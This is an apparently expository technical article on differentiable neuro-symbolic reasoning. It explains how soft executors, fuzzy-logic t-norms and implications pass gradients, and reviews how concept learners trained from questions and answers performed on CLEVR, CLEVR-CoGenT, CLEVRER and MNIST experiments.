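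With minimum and maximum, the error on the yes-or-no question turns the embedding of "cube" towards the shape of object 1 but does not change the embedding of "red". The error on the counting question does turn "red" away from green, but only through object 3.

The same derivative also changes the colour operator and the network that extracts the features, so that the object's colour vector moves towards "red" too. Because all objects in all pictures share these parameters, a correction that starts from one cube slightly changes how the system represents every other object.

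### Is the executor reversible?

Susskind and colleagues say backpropagation is possible because the soft executor is "fully reversible", whereas Boolean circuits generally are not. In computing, an operation is reversible if its output determines its input. The exact "and" is not reversible, because an output of 0 could come from 00, 01 or 10.

The inputs to a soft operation can't be recovered from its output either. A count of 1.2 could come from the mask (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) or from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). If a minimum is 0.3, one of the two inputs is 0.3, but it could be either one, and the other could be anything from 0.3 to 1. The gradient still passed through both operations in the examples above, because the computer had stored the inputs during the forward pass and backpropagation didn't have to work them out from the output.

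The Toffoli gate, the opposite case, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it is reversible. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the "and" of the other two. With enough spare bits, Toffoli gates can compute any Boolean function, so an engineer could rebuild an exact executor from reversible gates. This wouldn't help with training, because the executor would still have to threshold the scores to turn them into bits, and the derivative of that step would still be zero.

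One can also soften the gate by treating its three inputs as independent probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. The third output is then $c + ab - 2abc$. This formula has useful derivatives, but the softened gate is no longer invertible, because when $ab = 0.5$ the third output is 0.5 whatever $c$ is, so $c$ cannot be recovered.

| Operation | Can the inputs be recovered? | Does a gradient pass? |
|---|---|---|
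| Exact "and" | no | no |
| Toffoli gate on bits | yes | no |
| Sum of a mask | no | yes |
| Minimum | no | yes, to one input |
| Sigmoid | yes | yes |

Some neural networks are reversible, which reduces the memory needed to train them. Gomez and colleagues built image classifiers in which each layer's inputs can be computed from its outputs, so training doesn't need to store most of the intermediate values. This requires about a third more arithmetic. Ordinary residual networks of similar size, which are not reversible, learned about equally well. The error on ImageNet was 23.01% for the ordinary network and 23.10% for the reversible one. The feature extractor in the concept learner is an ordinary residual network, and such networks usually contain a few layers that discard information.

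So training needs the executor to be differentiable. A soft executor can also run backwards in a sense that is more interesting than recovering the inputs.

### What an answer implies about each object

Someone who learns that the scene contains a red cube can update their beliefs about the objects. Object 1 was probably red already, and now it is slightly more likely to be. A statement's probability before the answer is known is its prior, and its probability given the answer is its posterior. If the executor computes exact probabilities, backpropagation computes the difference between the two.

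The derivation starts from a formula that Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, call WeightME. They use it to estimate gradients by sampling when an exact calculation would take too long. Let $x$ be a statement such as "object 1 is red", $p$ its prior, and $P(A)$ the probability of the right answer. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log P(A)}{\partial p} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(x \text{ true})}{p} - \frac{\mathbb{1}(x \text{ false})}{1-p}\right]$$

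The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The average runs over all the ways the scene could be that give the right answer, weighted by their probabilities. In that average, $x$ is true with its posterior probability, $q$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{\partial \log P(A)}{\partial p} = \frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

The score $p$ comes from a sigmoid with some logit $z$, and the slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, which cancels the denominator:

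$$\frac{\partial \log P(A)}{\partial z} = q - p$$

This holds in the scene. If object 1 were certainly red, the probability of a red cube somewhere would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.82 × 0.91 ≈ 0.851. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that object 1 is red is 0.9 × 0.851 / 0.791 ≈ 0.968, a rise of 0.068. Backpropagation gave an effect of 0.755 on the log-probability, and multiplying this by the slope, 0.9 × 0.1, also gives 0.068.

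A similar rule applies to the material question. Given the answer "metal", the probability that the question refers to object 1 rises from 0.881 to 0.958, and the difference is the +0.077 found earlier.

The link between derivatives and posteriors is older than neuro-symbolic learning. Darwiche's *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2000) used it in the other direction, to get posteriors from derivatives. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with tables of how they depend on each other. Darwiche turned such a network into a polynomial with an on-off indicator for each value of each variable. The polynomial's value is the probability of the evidence, and its derivative with respect to an indicator, divided by that value, is a posterior. In Darwiche's small example, the evidence has probability 0.3 and the derivative for a second variable being true is 0.03, so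 the posterior probability that this variable is true is 0.1. One backward pass yields the posteriors of all the variables.

Programmers now use the trick routinely. In *SynJax*, Stanojević and Sartran (2023) describe a software library for structures such as parse trees. The library finds the probability of each part of a structure by backpropagating through the logarithm of a total. They quote Eisner's remark that two classic algorithms for this job "are just backprop".

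*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) proves that, when inference is exact, training through the program gives the same gradient as a two-step procedure that first computes the posteriors, then trains the network on them as fixed labels with the usual classifier loss. This equality makes an answer equivalent to a set of labels for concept learning. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020) had derived the gradient in a similar form, as an average over the posterior, and noted that the number of cases to sum grows exponentially.

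So for one training step, the answer "yes" has the same effect as labeling object 1 as 96.8% red and 93.6% a cube. Unlike a human annotator's labels, these depend on the network's current scores. If the network has learned "red" incorrectly, the labels will partly repeat the error.

### How far minimum and maximum depart from this

The next table compares the exact change in each probability with the derivative that minimum and maximum give for the same logit. It also covers the case where the right answer is "no".

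| Score | Prior | Posterior after "yes" | Exact change | Min and max | Posterior after "no" | Exact change | Min and max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1, red | 0.90 | 0.968 | +0.068 | 0 | 0.643 | −0.257 | 0 |
| Object 1, cube | 0.80 | 0.936 | +0.136 | +0.200 | 0.286 | −0.514 | −0.800 |
| Object 2, red | 0.60 | 0.623 | +0.023 | 0 | 0.512 | −0.088 | 0 |
| Object 2, cube | 0.30 | 0.341 | +0.041 | 0 | 0.146 | −0.154 | 0 |
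| Object 3, red | 0.10 | 0.124 | +0.024 | 0 | 0.011 | −0.089 | 0 |
| Object 3, cube | 0.90 | 0.903 | +0.003 | 0 | 0.890 | −0.010 | 0 |

The values +0.200 and −0.800 are what the identity would give if the answer had settled whether object 1 is a cube, moving its probability from 0.8 to 1 or to 0. Using minimum and maximum in effect treats the answer as a statement about a single score. This approximation is worse for "no" than for "yes", because a "no" rules out all three objects as red cubes, but only object 1's shape score is corrected.

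If the network's probabilities are right, scenes like this one contain a red cube 79.1% of the time. For every score, the rises after "yes" then cancel the falls after "no", so training does not, on average, move scores that are already correct.

Maene and colleagues compared approximate gradients with exact ones on much larger problems. They took logical formulas from model-counting competitions, set the probabilities near 0.5, and measured cosine similarity. It was 0.09 to 0.11 for minimum and maximum, and 0.54 to 0.64 for the product rules. On a set of traffic rules for self-driving cars, the similarities were 0.19 and 0.92, respectively. On the small scene here, the similarity is 0.72 for minimum and maximum. With hundreds of variables, a gradient with one nonzero entry is bound to point in a very different direction from the exact one, so the competition results probably overstate the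 problem for questions about ten objects. Training also adds up the gradients from many questions, and different questions reach different scores.

There is also no obvious way to reinterpret what minimum and maximum compute. In *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, Maene and De Raedt (2025) generalise the gradient to many pairs of operations that can replace addition and multiplication. The generalised gradient gives the conditional probabilities that learning needs when the values are ordinary probabilities, but they list no corresponding task for maximum and minimum.

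Product rules match the identity only when the probabilities they compute are exact. In the example, these probabilities are exact if the six scores are independent, because the program uses each score once. If a program filters by "red" twice, both the answer and the gradient are wrong.

An inexact answer can produce a correction that the evidence doesn't support, as in the earlier scene with a red block, a blue block and a sphere of each colour. Whichever block is the cube, one of the spheres shares its colour, so the answer "yes" gives no information about which block it is, and the exact gradient is zero. The soft executor, however, returns about 0.5. If the network slightly favours the red block, at 0.51 to 0.49, `exist` takes the red sphere's 0.51, and backpropagation raises the red block's logit with a derivative of 0.49. Labelling the red block as the cube would produce the same correction.

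## What the concept learner learned from questions and answers

The examples so far started from the right program. Mao and colleagues gave their concept learner only the question in English, so it had to find the program while it was still learning what "red" looks like. A network called the semantic parser reads the question $Q$ and gives each possible program $P$ a probability. Training looks for the perception parameters $\Theta_v$ and the parser parameters $\Theta_s$ that make the right answer as probable as possible, averaged over the programs the parser might pick:

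$$\max_{\Theta_v,\,\Theta_s}\ \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \text{Parser}(Q;\,\Theta_s)}\Big[\Pr[A = \text{Executor}(\text{Perception}(S; \Theta_v), P)]\Big]$$

Learning concepts and learning to choose the right program depend on each other. While the learner's concept of "red" is still wrong, even the right program gives wrong answers and looks like a bad choice. When the program is wrong, the learner adjusts the wrong set of concepts in response to the error in its answer.

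### How the parser learns

Soft execution helps with only half of this problem. Once the program is fixed, the error passes back through its steps to the concepts. But the choice of program stays discrete, because each step is either `filter` or `relate`, never a blend of the two.

The parser builds a program from the outermost operation inward. For "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?" it picks `query`, chooses "color" from the concept words in the question, and then picks the operation that supplies the object, continuing down to `scene`. It receives only the type of each concept word, such as "object property" or "relation", so it handles "red" and "purple" the same way.

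The parser learns by trial and error, like that of Yi and colleagues. It samples a program and runs it to get an answer. If the answer is right, the program is made more probable using REINFORCE, a general method for learning from rewards. A wrong answer gets no reward and changes nothing. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* points out that this makes learning slow when few programs give the right answer.

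The soft executor can help a little here, because it gives the right answer a probability. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering*, trained their own version of the concept learner with the logarithm of this probability as the reward. A program that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 then earns a higher reward than one that gives it 0.05. But the reward still doesn't show which step of the program to change.

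Later in training, Mao and colleagues replaced the sampling with a search. They held the concepts fixed and converted the scores to definite classifications, so an exact executor would be enough to run the programs. They ran every possible program for a question, kept the ones that gave the right answer, and trained the parser on these as if they were labels.

### Spurious programs

Some of the programs that pass this test are wrong. Suppose a question mentions a sphere and a cube and asks about the red thing to the left of the sphere. A program that looks to the left of the cube will still pass if the same red object is to the left of both. Mao and colleagues call such programs spurious. Other programs are equivalent to each other, so ambiguity between them is harmless. For example, a program can compare the colours of the cube and the sphere directly, or look for a sphere among the things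 that share the cube's colour.

The obvious loss adds up $-\log \Pr[p]$ over the set $\mathbb{Q}$ of successful programs. It is smallest when all of them are equally probable, so it treats a spurious program as being as good as the right one. Mao and colleagues weighted each term by the program's current probability:

$$\ell = \sum_{p \in \mathbb{Q}} \text{stop\_gradient}(\Pr[p]) \cdot (-\log \Pr[p])$$

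The function `stop_gradient` makes backpropagation treat the weight as a constant. This loss has the same gradient as the negative of the total probability of the successful programs.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the parser gives the right program a probability of 0.5, a spurious one 0.3 and a hopeless one 0.2. In scene 1 the right and spurious programs both succeed, and in scene 2 only the right one does. If the parser chooses among the three with a softmax, the two losses push the softmax inputs as follows:

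| Program | Unweighted, scene 1 | Unweighted, scene 2 | Sum | Weighted, scene 1 | Weighted, scene 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Spurious | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Hopeless | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.26 |

Over the two scenes together, the spurious program gains without the weights but loses with them. The weighted pushes are the "posterior minus prior" from the previous section, multiplied by the total probability of the successful programs. The method needs scenes in which the spurious program fails, and if there are few of them, the program can persist for a long time.

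Spurious programs also appeared in earlier systems. Yi and colleagues found that IEP, which uses one neural network to write programs and another to run them, tended to produce long, wrong programs that led to the right answer. Even after training on 9,000 labelled programs, it recovered only about half of the true ones. The concept learner's parser was trained without labelled programs, yet over 99.9% of its programs gave the right answer when Mao and colleagues ran them on the objects' true attributes.

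### Easy scenes and questions first

Mao and colleagues also used a curriculum, which orders the training data from easy to hard. The first lesson covers only the properties of objects, with questions such as "What is the shape of the red object?" The second adds relations such as "left of", while the concepts from the first lesson stay frozen. The third uses the full range of CLEVR questions. At first only the parser learns from them, and then all the parts train together. The scenes grow from three objects to ten as training progresses.

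The system failed without this arrangement. When Mao and colleagues used full-sized scenes from the start, its perception stayed about as accurate as random guessing, even on questions from the first lesson. When they mixed easy and hard questions, the joint training of perception and the parser did not converge.

The size of the scene matters, probably because the gradient is split among the objects. Suppose the answer to "What is the shape of the red object?" is "cube". An untrained network can't yet identify the red object, so it gives every object the same probability, and each object's "cube" score gets an equal share of the correction. In a scene with three objects, a third of the correction goes to the red object. With ten objects, only a tenth does, and the rest is noise that has to cancel out over many pictures.

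Li and colleagues compared training with no curriculum, with a fixed curriculum like that of Mao and colleagues, and with a curriculum that adapts to the learner. The table shows the percentage of CLEVR validation questions answered correctly.

| Training iterations | No curriculum | Fixed curriculum | Adaptive curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 53.9 |
| 280,000 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 97.1 |
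| 420,000 | 43.4 | 57.2 | 98.5 |
| 700,000 | 44.7 | 95.9 | 99.3 |

Always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores about 42%, so the learner without a curriculum had learned almost nothing after 700,000 iterations. But Li and colleagues report that it converged after about 1.2 million iterations, compared with 800,000 for the fixed curriculum and 400,000 for the adaptive one. A curriculum may therefore speed up learning without being strictly necessary.

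The adaptive curriculum uses a model from educational testing to estimate how hard each concept is and how well the learner has learned it so far. From these estimates it predicts the chance of a right answer to each question, and it leaves out questions that are too easy or too hard. The cut-off needs to be chosen carefully, because when Li and colleagues excluded too many hard questions, accuracy was still only 70% after 770,000 iterations.

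The order of lessons in the fixed curriculum also depended on the questions' underlying programs, although the parser trained without program labels. Mao and colleagues assigned questions to lessons by program depth, roughly the number of nested operations. CLEVR's generator supplies this number, but someone would have to estimate it for questions written by people.

In CLEVR's questions, a filter always follows a relation, as in "the cubes left of the sphere", and the system learned relations poorly from them. Taking the minimum of the two scores may be part of the reason, because training then corrects the relation score only for objects where it is lower than the filter score. So Mao and colleagues also had to add a simpler type of question, such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?"

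### The results of 2019

Several neural networks already answered 97 to 99% of CLEVR questions correctly when Mao and colleagues published their results. The concept learner matched them after training on only 5,000 of the 70,000 images, with 20 generated questions for each. It answered 98.9% of the validation questions correctly, and training on the full set raised this only to 99.2%. MAC, the network Hudson and Manning introduced in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), had also reached 98.9% without program labels, but with all the data. It answers a question through a series of steps that attend to parts of the question and the picture. TbD, which assembles a network of attention modules to match each program, reached 99.1% with 700,000 labelled programs.

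Mao and colleagues also checked the concepts against the objects' true attributes. The concept learner classified about 99% of object properties correctly. It did less well on spatial relations, which CLEVR questions test only indirectly.

The difference was largest when all the systems had a tenth of the training images. Mao and colleagues report 98.9% for the concept learner, 67.3% for MAC and 54.2% for TbD. Hudson and Manning report 85.5% for MAC with a tenth of the data, but they drew a random tenth of the questions rather than of the images. CLEVR has about ten training questions per image, so their sample still covered about 65% of the images. In their 2025 review, Mao and colleagues put the concept learner's lead over all other systems at 14%, which fits Hudson and Manning's figure for MAC better than the 67.3% they reported earlier. The concept learner is ahead on either figure, but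 the size of its lead depends on whether the images or the questions are sampled.

Mao and colleagues attribute the advantage to what each system has to learn. The concept learner has to learn what the concepts look like and how to translate questions, but it doesn't have to learn to count, because a programmer has already written `count`. MAC and TbD have to learn to count from examples.

Three further tests measured how well the concepts carry over to new situations:

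- **A new colour.** The systems first trained on images without purple objects, then on 100 images that each contained at least one. The concept learner answered 93.9% of questions about scenes with purple objects correctly, 4.6 percentage points more than IEP and 6.1 more than TbD. It already had an operator that extracts colour, so it mainly needed a new embedding for "purple".
- **Fuller scenes and longer programs.** The systems trained on scenes with fewer than six objects and on programs less than five levels deep. On scenes and questions of any size, the concept learner scored 98.8%, TbD 91.9% and IEP 90.9%. The parsers had already seen the full range of questions, so the test was about running long programs rather than finding them. A hand-written executor has a built-in advantage here, because a longer program only repeats operations it already has.
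- **Captions.** Mao and colleagues reused the concepts to match pictures with captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder." They trained a new parser but left perception unchanged. The system scored 97.0%, compared with 68.9% for a standard neural network.

### New pairings of colour and shape

CLEVR-CoGenT is a version of CLEVR that tests whether a system has confused two concepts. In split A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In split B, cubes and cylinders swap these colours. Spheres can have any colour in both splits. A system that trains on split A can tell cubes from cylinders by colour, but this rule fails on split B.

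When the concept learner learned everything from split A, Mao and colleagues found that it classified shapes by colour and generalised poorly. It scored 98.8% on split A and 98.9% on split B when they froze attribute operators they had already trained and learned only the concept embeddings and the parser from split A. Those operators already separated shape from colour.

NS-VQA, the exact system of Yi and colleagues, had the same problem and a similar remedy. With perception trained on labelled objects from split A, it scored 99.8% on split A and 63.9% on split B. With perception trained on ordinary CLEVR images, it scored 99.7% on split B. A third version recognised shapes from grey-scale images, so colour could not mislead it, and it scored 98.4% on split B without training on any of that split. Success on this test therefore depends on how perception was trained, not on whether the executor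 is soft or exact.

### What the researchers supplied

The concept learner had the pretrained detector and feature network, the list of concept words, and a complete set of hand-written operations. Experiments by Mao and colleagues give an idea of how much some of this help contributed.

Starting the feature network from random parameters lowered accuracy on CLEVR from 98.9% to 98.2%, so the photographs helped but were not essential. Two tests of the detector's contribution used MAC trained on a tenth of the data. Giving MAC the outlines of the objects raised its score only from 67.3% to 68.4%, and replacing the picture with a list of object features lowered it to 51.2%. Knowing where the objects are is evidently not enough to explain the concept learner's lead, although MAC's design may be badly suited to lists of objects.

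No experiment removed the hand-written operations or the list of concept words. Both are easy to write for CLEVR, which has a small vocabulary and questions made from templates.

### Exact and soft systems on pictures

NS-VQA, the natural system to compare with the concept learner, reached 99.8% accuracy on CLEVR, against 98.9% for the concept learner trained on 5,000 images. But NS-VQA needed labelled objects and 270 labelled programs. Its accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and to 74.4% with 90.

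The concept learner needed no attribute labels because the soft executor let errors pass back through the program to the concepts. It also needed no program labels, but that was because of the curriculum, the search and the rules for finding concept words, all of which could be combined with an exact executor.

Training on answers can work better than training on labels. On scenes from the video game Minecraft, where objects often hide each other, the concept learner scored 93.3% and NS-VQA scored 87.7%. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the way NS-VQA gets its training labels, by matching each detected box with a true object. When objects overlap, the boxes are inaccurate and some get the wrong label. For example, a box around half a pig and half a tree might be labeled a pig. The concept learner's boxes are also inaccurate, but it doesn't train on labels for them.

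### Exact and soft systems on videos

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) extended the CLEVR idea to 20,000 five-second videos of colliding objects, with more than 300,000 questions. Descriptive questions are about what happens in the video, explanatory ones about what caused an event, predictive ones about what will happen next, and counterfactual ones about what would have happened without a certain object. The researchers also built NS-DR, which predicts how the objects move and runs each program with an exact executor. They trained it on 4,000 frames with labelled outlines and attributes, on labelled collisions, and on 1,000 labelled programs.

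In *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) built the Dynamic Concept Learner (DCL), a differentiable system for the same videos. It also used 1,000 labelled programs, but no labels for attributes or collisions. It learned concepts such as "moving" and "collide" from questions and answers, by comparing features with embeddings as the earlier concept learner did. Its executor is only partly soft. To find "the cube", for example, it picks the most probable object instead of averaging over candidates.

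The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly. All questions except the descriptive ones are multiple choice, and a multiple-choice answer counts as correct only if the system judges every option correctly.

| System | Attribute and collision labels | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | yes | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
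| NS-DR, collisions found from changes in speed | attributes only | 85.8 | 74.3 | 54.1 | 42.0 |
| DCL | no | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| DCL with labels added | yes | 91.4 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 46.9 |

DCL beat NS-DR on every type of question with fewer labels, and by more than 13 points on predictions. The executor does not deserve all the credit, because DCL also tracks objects differently, using its learned concepts of colour, shape and material to tell apart objects that pass close to each other. It also draws the predicted future as new frames, then looks for collisions in them with the same concept it uses for the original video. Such choices can matter a lot. When Yi and colleagues changed only how NS-DR detects collisions (second row), its score on predictions fell by 14.6 points.

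The last two rows are better evidence about labels, because they compare the same system with and without them. Adding the labels changed no score by more than 0.8 points and slightly lowered the score on explanatory questions, so labels helped very little here for a system that can learn concepts from answers.

This holds only for concepts that the questions test well. DCL recognised colours, shapes and materials with over 99% accuracy, but "moving" with only 89.7%. It tended to classify slow objects as stationary, and Chen and colleagues suspect that few of the training questions were about them.

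None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the executor. A direct test would keep the detector, parser, curriculum and questions the same, and train the concepts once through a soft executor and once through an exact one. Backpropagation can't train the exact version, so researchers would need another way to turn a wrong answer into a correction, and the result would depend on how good that method was.

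## Soft versions of and, or and if-then

The 2019 concept learner computes "and" as the minimum of two scores, while its 2022 successor multiplies them. Both rules match ordinary "and" when each score is 0 or 1. Infinitely many other functions also match it in those four cases, but errors propagate back through them in very different ways.

Fuzzy logic, the study of statements that are true to a degree, narrows the choice. Its candidates for "and" are the t-norms. A t-norm $T$ takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a third. Neither the order nor the grouping of its inputs matters, raising an input never lowers the output, and $T(1, a) = a$, so adding a certain truth changes nothing. Each t-norm has a matching "or", which comes from De Morgan's law that "a or b" means "not both false":

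$$S(a,b) = 1 - T(1-a,\, 1-b)$$

The table applies the three best-known t-norms to the reddish cylinder from the earlier scene, with $a = 0.6$ for "red" and $b = 0.3$ for "cube". The derivatives are in the same order.

| Family | And | Value | Derivatives | Or | Value | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a,b)$ | 0.3 | 0, 1 | $\max(a,b)$ | 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| Product | $ab$ | 0.18 | 0.3, 0.6 | $a+b-ab$ | 0.72 | 0.7, 0.4 |
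| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\, a+b-1)$ | 0 | 0, 0 | $\min(1,\, a+b)$ | 0.9 | 1, 1 |

While Gödel gives the highest probability of a red cube that the two scores allow, Łukasiewicz gives the lowest.

The derivative of the product "and" with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the derivative of the product "or" is $1-b$. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, find the "or" sensible because it raises one input most when the other is low. They find the "and" less sensible because if both inputs are 0.1, the statement is almost certainly false and needs a large correction, yet both derivatives are only 0.1. The Łukasiewicz "and" has derivatives of 1 when $a + b$ is above 1 and 0 when it is below.

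A programmer can end up using one of these functions without choosing it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) shows that an existing method for evaluating rules with matrices in effect computes the Łukasiewicz "and".

### Every object, or at least one

"All the objects are red" is a long "and", and "some object is red" is a long "or". Chaining a t-norm therefore gives a soft "for all", and chaining its matching "or" gives a soft "there exists". Another option is a generalised mean, with a setting $p$ that determines how much the extreme values count:

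$$\text{exists} = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^p\Big)^{1/p} \qquad\quad \text{for all} = 1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-x_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

As $p$ grows, these approach the maximum and the minimum. The three objects in the scene had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for "red":

| Operators | All are red | Derivatives | Some are red | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 1, 0, 0 |
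| Product | 0.054 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.54 | 0.964 | 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Generalised means, $p = 2$ | 0.43 | 0.06, 0.23, 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.05 |

The Łukasiewicz "for all" has a nonzero derivative only when the average score is above $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.9 for ten objects. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this holds for a fraction $1/n!$ of all possible inputs, which is half of them for two objects and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

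The product has a milder form of the same problem. With a hundred objects at 0.9 each, the derivative for any one of them is $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the derivative for an object with score $x_i$ becomes $1/x_i$, whatever the other scores are. This is 1.11 for an object at 0.9 and 10 for one at 0.1. But the result is no longer between 0 and 1, so this only works if "for all" is the outermost operation in the rule.

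### Three faults in the gradient

*sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) names three problems that soft logic can cause with gradients. A single-passing operator, such as the minimum or maximum, gives a nonzero derivative to at most one input. A gradient vanishes if it is zero or close to zero over a region, as happens with the Łukasiewicz operators and with products of many factors. It explodes if it grows without limit, as $1/x$ does when $x$ approaches 0.

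Van Krieken and colleagues prove that any composition of single-passing functions is also single-passing. In $\max(\min(a,b), \min(c,d))$, for example, the maximum passes the error to the larger of the two minimums, which passes it to the smaller of its own two inputs. Every other route includes a multiplication by zero. Adding more layers can't help, because each added function also passes the error to at most one of its inputs.

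So if a program uses only minimums and maximums, each answer corrects one score, however many objects and filters there are. This is why the network learned nothing about "red" from the question "Is there a red cube?" In the concept learner, the proposition applies to filters, intersections, unions and `exist`. It does not apply to counts, because they add up the whole mask, or to relations and queries, because they take weighted averages.

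The problem is worse when a rule covers a whole batch of training data. If "for all" is computed as a minimum, only the worst example gets a correction, and that example may be a real exception to the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues imagine a raven painted red. Training on "all ravens are black" would then concentrate on that raven, even though the network was right that it isn't black.

Training with single-passing operators can also get stuck. For example, if $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, the Gödel value of "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is 0.4 and depends only on $a$, so training raises $a$. Once $a$ passes 0.5, "not a" becomes the smaller part and training lowers $a$ again. So $a$ hovers around 0.5 while $b$ and $c$ never change, although setting $a$ and $c$ to 1 would make the statement true. From random starting values, van Krieken and colleagues reached a full solution 88.8% of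 the time. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes a remedy called the Gödel Trick, which adds random noise to the parameters so that the gradient reaches different inputs from step to step.

The minimum does have one advantage over the product. Its derivative with respect to the smaller input is exactly 1, so the error signal doesn't shrink as it passes back through a long program.

### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

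CLEVR programs contain no "if-then", but background knowledge often takes that form. The rule "if it is a raven, it is black" fails only for a raven that isn't black. If a network gives an object a probability of 0.9 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black", training can make the object fit the rule better by raising the probability of "black" or lowering that of "raven".

"If a then c" has two standard soft versions. An S-implication rewrites it as "not a, or c" and uses a soft "or". An R-implication takes the largest number $z$ for which $T(a, z)$ does not exceed $c$. The table applies both to this object. The last two columns show how strongly each implication raises "black" and lowers "raven".

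| Implication | Formula | Value | Raises "black" | Lowers "raven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene–Dienes (S, Gödel) | $\max(1-a,\, c)$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reichenbach (S, product) | $1-a+ac$ | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz (both S and R) | $\min(1,\, 1-a+c)$ | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel (R) | 1 if $a \le c$, otherwise $c$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen (R, product) | 1 if $a \le c$, otherwise $c/a$ | 0.22 | 1.11 | 0.25 |

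R-implications have a zero derivative whenever $a \le c$, which is at least half of all cases. The derivative of the Goguen implication can also become very large. If "raven" is 0.1 and "black" is 0, the derivative with respect to "black" is 10, so training pushes "black" up strongly even though the object is almost certainly not a raven.

The Reichenbach implication has a less obvious problem. Its derivative with respect to the premise has magnitude $1-c$, so an object that is clearly neither black nor a raven still lowers "raven" at full strength, even though it already satisfies the rule. Most things in the world are neither black nor ravens, so most of the training signal lowers the premise. Van Krieken and colleagues connect this imbalance to a puzzle by the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which a green apple seems to be evidence that all ravens are black, because that statement is equivalent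 to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven".

Both repairs can also happen at once. If an object starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", following the Reichenbach gradient takes these values to about 0.3 and 1. The rule about ravens has then changed the network's classification of the object from probably a raven to probably not a raven.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these operators on MNIST, a set of pictures of handwritten digits. They gave the network labels for 1% of the pictures and used logical rules to learn from the rest. A second network judged whether two pictures showed the same digit. The rules were, for example, that two zeros are the same digit, that anything the same as a zero is a zero, and that "same" works in both directions. Training combined the ordinary loss on the labelled pictures with a loss for breaking the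 rules on the unlabelled ones.

The next table shows accuracy on test digits when all the operators came from one t-norm and the implication was an S-implication. The Yager family of t-norms has a parameter $p$. It gives the Łukasiewicz t-norm at $p = 1$ and approaches the minimum as $p$ grows.

| Operators | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels only, no rules | 95.18 |
| Product | 96.5 |
| Yager, $p = 20$ | 95.6 |
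| Gödel | 95.3 |
| Yager, $p = 1.5$ | 95.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 |
| Yager, $p = 2$ | 77.7 |

Most of the rules did little or nothing. With Yager at $p = 1.5$, the gradient was zero for the whole run, so the network learned only from the labels. Yager at $p = 2$ did far worse than using no rules.

The comparison favours the product because its rules had ten times the weight of the others' and its "for all" used the logarithm. A further test gave every run the higher weight and varied only the "for all" within a mixed set of operators. The logarithm of the product scored 96.3%, the generalised mean with $p = 2$ 96.2%, the minimum 86.6% and Łukasiewicz 78.2%. A higher weight would therefore probably not have brought the other t-norms level with the product, but much of the product's lead may come from the logarithm.

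The imbalance in implication was clear in the product run, where 92% of the gradient lowered premises and 8% raised conclusions. Of the gradient that lowered premises, 99% was correct, but this is easy to achieve because two random pictures are both zeros only about 1% of the time, so denying "both are zeros" is nearly always right. The gradient that raised conclusions was correct 72% of the time, against about 10% for guessing.

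However, results get worse when training can't lower the truth value of an implication's premise. The Łukasiewicz and Gödel implications have the same derivative with respect to the conclusion, but the Gödel implication never changes the premise. With the other operators held fixed, Łukasiewicz scored 96.0% and Gödel 90.5%, so the frequent, easy corrections to premises seem to be useful.

A second set of rules, about pairs of digits that add up to 9, changed the ranking. Van Krieken and colleagues used a mixed set of operators and varied only "and" and "or", keeping the rest fixed. Product scored 20.3% and Gödel 20.4%, while Łukasiewicz and Yager with $p = 1.5$ both reached 97.0%. Vanishing gradients matter less in an "and" with two inputs than in a "for all" over a whole batch. The choice of an operator evidently depends on the others used with it.

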